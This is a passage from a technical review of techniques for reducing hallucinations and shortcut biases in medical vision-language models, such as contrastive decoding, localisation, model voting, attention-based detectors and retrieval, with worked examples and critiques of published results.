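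A developer who fine-tunes a biased model should therefore expect some of the bias to survive, but the evidence doesn't show that bias can be removed only during pretraining. A stronger test would fine-tune two copies of a model with a biased encoder on data where the cue no longer predicts the disease, freezing the encoder in one copy and training it in the other. Comparing the copies' fabrications and omissions at a second hospital, where the cue relates to the disease differently, would show whether retraining the encoder was necessary.

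## Debiasing when the model answers

A hospital that buys a model usually can't retrain it, so many researchers change only how the trained model produces its answers. Li and colleagues, for example, steered a report generator's hidden states away from invented comparisons.

Some of these methods reduce the influence of a shortcut on the answer. Others leave the model's biased answer unchanged and use a vote or a detector to decide whether to show it.

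### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding runs the model twice, once with the image and once with a degraded image or none, and penalises answers that stay likely without the evidence. Each answer gets the score

(1 + a) log P(answer | image, question) − a log P(answer | degraded image, question)

where a sets the strength of the correction. The method then converts the scores back into probabilities that add up to 1. In a report, it does this for every token.

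Suppose a = 1, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% with the image and 75% without it. "Yes" gets 0.60² / 0.75 = 0.48 and "no" gets 0.40² / 0.25 = 0.64, so the corrected probability of "yes" is 43% and the answer becomes "no". The image was evidence against the finding, but without the correction it was too weak to outweigh the model's prior.

Now suppose the probabilities are 70% with the image and 90% without it. The corrected probability is 38%, so the method again switches to "no". If the patient has the finding, this switch turns a correct answer into an omission.

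The formula seems to remove the language prior, but it doesn't. If the second run gives exactly the language prior, the score equals

log P(answer | question) + (1 + a) × (the image's contribution)

The correction leaves the prior in place and, with a = 1, counts the image's contribution twice. In the first example, the prior odds are 3 to 1, the image halves them to 1.5 to 1, and the correction halves them again to 0.75 to 1. This helps if the model gives the image too little weight, but makes the answer worse if the model already weights the image properly.

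Contrastive decoding can correct a shortcut in the text, but it can strengthen one in the image. A chest drain is part of the image, so if a model mistakes drains for pneumothorax, the correction gives the drain even more weight. If a model ignores the image, it gives the same probabilities in both runs, and the correction changes nothing.

### The choice of the second run

The best-known version, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), adds noise to the image for the second run. *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the image out instead. Ren, Yu and colleagues argue that hallucinated objects in everyday photographs come mainly from the language part of the model. When LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model, answered wrongly, its output was closer to the text-only output than when it answered correctly. On the questions it got wrong, its image encoder alone detected with 83% accuracy whether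 the object was present.

That 83% is weaker evidence than it looks. The encoder's precision and recall (83.71% and 98.33%) imply that the object was present in about 82% of those photographs, so always answering "present" would have scored almost as well.

Adding noise has a different problem, which is that noise alone can make a model answer "no", as in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues. Suppose the correct answer is "no", and such a model gives "yes" a probability of 40% for the real X-ray and 5% for a noisy one. The correction raises the 40% to 89%, so the model now answers "yes" and fabricates a finding.

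In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested visual contrastive decoding (VCD) on LLaVA-1.5, using questions about everyday photographs. VCD moved 96.5% of the model's false "yes" answers further towards "yes". They also ranked all the "yes" answers by how strongly VCD pushed against them. If VCD targeted hallucinations, the false answers would rank highest, but the AUC was 0.523, close to chance. One reason is that the model could still extract much of the information about the object from the noisy image, so subtracting the noisy-image output largely cancelled that information.

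They then replaced the correction with a single number, the same for every question. The best number gave 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for the uncorrected model, and beat all three contrastive methods they tested. They seem to have chosen the number using the test questions, which would inflate its accuracy. Still, a constant contains no information about any image, so an improvement on a yes/no benchmark may only mean that the method moved the threshold for saying "yes".

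For captions, the choice of baseline matters. With VCD, 57.2% of LLaVA-1.5's captions contained an invented object, about the same as with random sampling (57.4%). Greedy decoding, which always chooses the likeliest token, lowered this to 50.0%. Contrastive methods usually include a rule that discards unlikely tokens, which makes sampling more like greedy decoding, so some of their reported benefit may come from this rule.

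### MedHEval's comparison of remedies

None of those models was medical. In *MedHEval*, Chang, Kass-Hout and colleagues (2025) applied seven remedies developed for everyday photographs to medical models. The table gives the models' accuracy on closed questions about chest X-rays and their CHAIR scores, which measure the share of things mentioned in a longer answer that are absent from the reference (lower is better).

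| Remedy | Accuracy, LLaVA-Med | Accuracy, LLaVA-Med-1.5 | CHAIR, LLaVA-Med | CHAIR, LLaVA-Med-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 68.4% | 20.9 | 19.7 |
| VCD | 69.7% | 67.2% | 20.2 | 21.1 |
| M3ID | 69.1% | 66.7% | 20.7 | 18.2 |
| AVISC | 71.2% | 66.5% | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| DAMRO | 70.0% | 65.4% | 19.3 | 18.3 |
| DoLa | 72.3% | 71.4% | 24.3 | 23.9 |
| PAI | 72.6% | 73.1% | 27.3 | 24.1 |
| OPERA | 73.2% | 74.2% | 16.4 | 21.0 |

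VCD and M3ID subtract the output of a run with a distorted or missing image, and neither improved accuracy on either model. AVISC and DAMRO correct uneven attention among the image tokens, with mixed results. Only DoLa, PAI and OPERA clearly raised accuracy. DoLa compares the outputs of the model's own layers, PAI strengthens attention to the image, and OPERA penalises a pattern of attention that tends to come with overconfident errors.

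Chang and colleagues cite PAI's gains as evidence that stronger visual grounding helps. But PAI had the worst CHAIR score on both models, and it lowered LLaVA-Med-1.5's recall from 13.3 to 7.8. With PAI, LLaVA-Med-1.5 therefore fabricated and omitted more in longer answers, although it did better on closed questions. OPERA had the best overall results, but it slightly worsened LLaVA-Med-1.5's CHAIR score.

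The remedies were less effective against errors of medical knowledge and mostly failed on questions that depended on the patient's history, where some made the models worse. Giving the image more weight can't supply a missing fact or help a model use a patient's record.

### Versions for radiology

The main radiology-specific version adds information from a second model. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CCD*, use a classifier trained on MIMIC-CXR to estimate the probability s of each of 14 findings. Findings above 50% go into an extra prompt, and the method averages the report generator's outputs with and without that prompt. It then raises or lowers the score of the words for a finding by

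0.5 × log [s / (1 − s)]

and limits the effect of very confident predictions. If the classifier gives a pneumothorax a probability of 90%, this step triples the odds of the word. A report generator that gave it 30% now gives it 56%, and writes it. If the classifier detected the disease, this prevents an omission. If it detected a chest drain, the result is a fabrication. The method can correct a habit of the report generator, but it also brings in any shortcuts that the classifier has learned.

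The researchers tested it on MAIRA-2, giving the model a single frontal X-ray. On MIMIC-CXR, the new method raised F1 for the 14 findings from 10.6 to 16.0 (on a scale of 0 to 100) and RadGraph F1 from 16.2 to 19.0. VCD raised F1 for the findings nearly as much, to 15.5, but slightly lowered RadGraph F1. So VCD can help a medical model on some measures, despite its results on LLaVA-Med. The new method raised RadGraph F1 only from 14.3 to 14.9 on CheXpert Plus, but from 16.5 to 21.1 on IU X-Ray, so the benefit extends beyond the hospital that supplied the classifier's training images.

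Other versions concentrate on one region of the image. *Anatomical Region-Guided Contrastive Decoding* (2025) requires a mask of the relevant anatomy and gives that region more weight. *Counterfactual Anatomy-guided Spatial-Temporal Decoding for Annotation-Free Hallucination Mitigation in Medical VLMs* (2026) builds on this method but finds the region automatically. A segmentation model, which outlines structures in an image, proposes candidate regions. The method hides them and looks for the one whose removal makes the answer less likely. The model relies on that region, but it may not be the right one. If the answer depends on a drain, the method could select the area around the drain and strengthen the shortcut.

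*CWCD* (2026) addresses the drop in a model's attention to the image as its report gets longer. It writes the report under eight anatomical headings and, for each one, contrasts the X-ray with a masked version. *LEAD* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) feeds features from an expert model into the language model's layers as it writes. This requires some training because the language model must learn how much of the expert's information to use at each layer.

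### Finding the region before answering

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (*Localizing Before Answering*, 2025) trained a model to locate the relevant region itself. They also built a benchmark, HEAL-MedVQA, with about 67,000 questions on chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR and VinDr-CXR collections. Many of the questions are about a disease in a particular place, such as pneumonia in the left lower lung. Three radiologists outlined eight anatomical structures in the test images.

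The benchmark's two shortcut tests start with questions that the model correctly answered "yes". One test replaces the disease or the location in the question. The other keeps the question but replaces part of the chest image with the same part from a patient without the diagnosis. The score in both is the share of answers that change to "no".

These scores need some caution because the new combination of disease and location only has to occur somewhere in the dataset. The patient may have it too, which would make "yes" the right answer. In the image test, as with CoFE's exchanged patches, a model might react to the edges of the pasted area. Pasting in the same area from a patient who has the disease would help to rule this out.

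The researchers' method, Localize-before-Answer (LobA), builds on LLaVA-Med and works in three steps:

1. The model states where the area named in the question is, and a segmentation model turns its internal vector into a mask.
2. The method doubles the attention weight of the image patches inside the mask, then rescales all the weights.
3. It applies contrastive decoding with a = 0.3, using the highlighted image for the first run and the ordinary image for the second.

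If the area originally received 20% of the attention, doubling its weight raises its share to 33%. If highlighting then raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 60%, the contrast raises it to 63%.

On MIMIC-CXR, pasting in tissue without the disease changed 69.6% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 73.4% of LobA's. On VinDr-CXR, it changed 68.0% and 70.1%. VCD's answers changed less often than plain LLaVA-Med's on both datasets, at 67.8% and 65.4%. So LobA made the answers depend somewhat more on the relevant region, but over a quarter of its "yes" answers stayed the same after the replacement.

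In a separate comparison, learning to locate the right area did little by itself, and most of the gain came from highlighting and contrast, which made the model use that area. On MIMIC-CXR, the F1 for yes/no questions was 0.722 for the starting model, 0.727 after it learned to locate the area, and 0.752 with highlighting and contrast. For open questions, the scores were 0.551, 0.544 and 0.581. The size of the gain on the image test is uncertain, because this comparison gives an average improvement of 1.6 percentage points while the main results imply about 3.

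Nguyen and colleagues do not report testing what happens when the highlighted location is wrong. An X-ray shows the patient's right lung on the left side of the picture. Suppose the model confuses the sides and highlights a healthy lung. If both areas started with 20% of the attention, the diseased one drops to about 17% instead of rising to 33%. The contrast then amplifies whatever change this makes to the answer. The most likely result is an omission, although a different disease in the highlighted area could lead to a fabrication. Researchers could measure this by giving the model deliberately wrong masks.

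LobA can correct a shortcut that relies on the wording of the question or on a distant part of the image, but it can't separate a pneumothorax from a drain in the same part of the chest, because a correct mask contains both.

### Voting among six models

Wang and Li combined the six models from HalluCXR by counting how many of them mentioned each finding. They also tried weighting each model's vote, either by how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy or by its past performance on that finding.

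| Rule for reporting a finding | Absent findings fabricated | Present findings omitted |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model mentions it | 32.9% | 12.4% |
| At least two | 14.9% | 30.0% |
| At least three | 5.4% | 53.0% |
| At least four | 0.8% | 72.7% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 9.9% | 35.8% |
| Vote weighted by past performance | 5.0% | 51.9% |

The headline 84.8% reduction in fabrication is a drop from 32.9% to 5.0%, while omissions rise from 12.4% to 51.9% in the same comparison. However, the baseline reports anything that any of the six models mentions, so it would be a poor choice for accuracy.

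The published figures also allow a comparison with a single model. Adding the fabrication rates for all six thresholds, from "at least one" to "all six", counts each model's fabrications once, so dividing the sum by six gives the average model's rate, 9.0%. The same calculation gives an average omission rate of 55.7%. Compared with the average model, the vote weighted by past performance slightly reduces omissions and cuts fabrications by about 44%, so the real benefit is smaller than 84.8%.

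Voting works when models make different mistakes. Suppose two models each fabricate an effusion in 20% of the patients without one, and a system reports an effusion only if both do. If their errors are independent, the system fabricates one in 4% of those patients. Wang and Li used the phi coefficient, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones, to measure how strongly models' errors were correlated. Phi averaged 0.46 across all pairs of models, which would raise the 4% to 11%. For the most similar pair, Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT, it was 0.82, which would raise the 4% to 17%, only slightly below the 20% for one model alone.

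Both models in that pair default to "yes" on yes/no questions. The correct answer was "no" for about 21% of those questions, and each model got about 21% wrong, the same error rate as always answering "yes". Gemini's errors were least correlated with those of Qwen2-VL (phi = 0.11), which defaults to "no". If every model in a vote had learned to expect a finding whenever a question names it, they would all wrongly answer "yes" when the finding was absent.

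The phi values are only a rough guide to such shared biases. They cover all three prompts, and every text-generating model made errors in over 96% of its outputs when asked for a differential diagnosis, so errors can coincide without a shared prior. Two outputs that both contain errors also may not contain the same error.

Voting across models removes errors that only one model makes but keeps those that most of the models share, and each model still uses its shortcuts. Weighting the votes can make this worse. The confidence-weighted vote gave Gemini 39.5% of the total weight, although Gemini had the highest error rate on normal images.

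### Warning signs in attention and length

After a model answers, a detector estimates whether the answer is false. *MAGIC* (Acharya, Oli and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of hallucination in how a model spreads its attention. It used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all image patches get equal attention and close to 1 when a few get nearly all of it. *MAGIC* calculated the coefficient separately for the image and the question, in each layer and each attention head (one of several parallel attention calculations within a layer). A simple classifier then used these values to predict whether the answer was a hallucination.

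In hallucinated answers, attention to the image tended to be more spread out, and attention to the question more concentrated. The classifier's AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.89 across LLaVA-Med and MedGemma on three medical VQA datasets, and was lowest on VQA-RAD (0.72 and 0.69). The classifier beat earlier attention-based detectors in five of the six comparisons, usually by a small margin.

The label "hallucinated" covered any answer with less than a perfect score on an automatic measure, so the detector may partly be recognising incomplete answers. It could also do well by recognising difficult types of question, if those produce different attention patterns.

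HalluCXR shows how much the type of question can contribute to such a result. Wang and Li found that output length predicted errors with an AUC of 0.782 overall. Within a single prompt, the AUC was 0.789 for differential diagnoses, 0.645 for descriptions and 0.449 for yes/no questions, where length was of no use. Longer outputs also contain more statements that could be wrong. Length may still be a good reason to check a report, but it does little to explain why the model made an error.

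MAGIC could miss image shortcuts altogether, because a model that reports a pneumothorax by concentrating on a chest drain may still appear to focus well on the image. The method also needs the model's attention weights, which commercial models don't usually provide. It only detects suspicious answers, which a hospital could then send to a radiologist. Acharya and colleagues leave correction to future work.

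### Retrieving outside knowledge

Retrieval adds text from an outside source to the model's input. If the text is another patient's report, the model may copy that patient's findings, as it did in the experiments in *When Retrieval Hurts*. The paper also describes a design for a component to control the influence of retrieved reports, but doesn't claim that it works.

Even text about the right patient can mislead a model. Zhang and colleagues added sections of the original reports to LLaVA-Med's prompt. Adding the Comparison section, which refers to earlier scans the model didn't have, lowered RadGraph F1 from 7.6 to 5.9. Adding all the sections lowered F1 for collapsed lung tissue from 43.1 to 22.2 but raised it for oedema from 11.6 to 19.2.

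General medical knowledge carries less of this risk because it contains no other patient's findings. *HalluciGuard-eye* (Wu, Ai and Wu, 2026) builds a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, with 47,832 medical concepts and 156,294 relationships. The system retrieves relevant facts when it interprets a photograph of the retina, and separate components check its statements against the image and those facts. The researchers report 42.2% fewer hallucinations than leading medical models. Removing retrieval lowered the system's factuality score by 9.4 percentage points on one dataset, which suggests that retrieval helped, although the researchers designed that score themselves.

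A knowledge graph can correct a model that has detected the lesions in an eye but assigned the wrong grade of diabetic retinopathy, because the definition of each grade is a general fact. But the graph has no information about whether a particular eye has a haemorrhage. If a shortcut leads the model to report a haemorrhage that isn't there, the graph may supply accurate facts about haemorrhages that make the false report more convincing. Only comparing the report with the image could catch the error, and the encoder used for that comparison may have learned shortcuts of its own.
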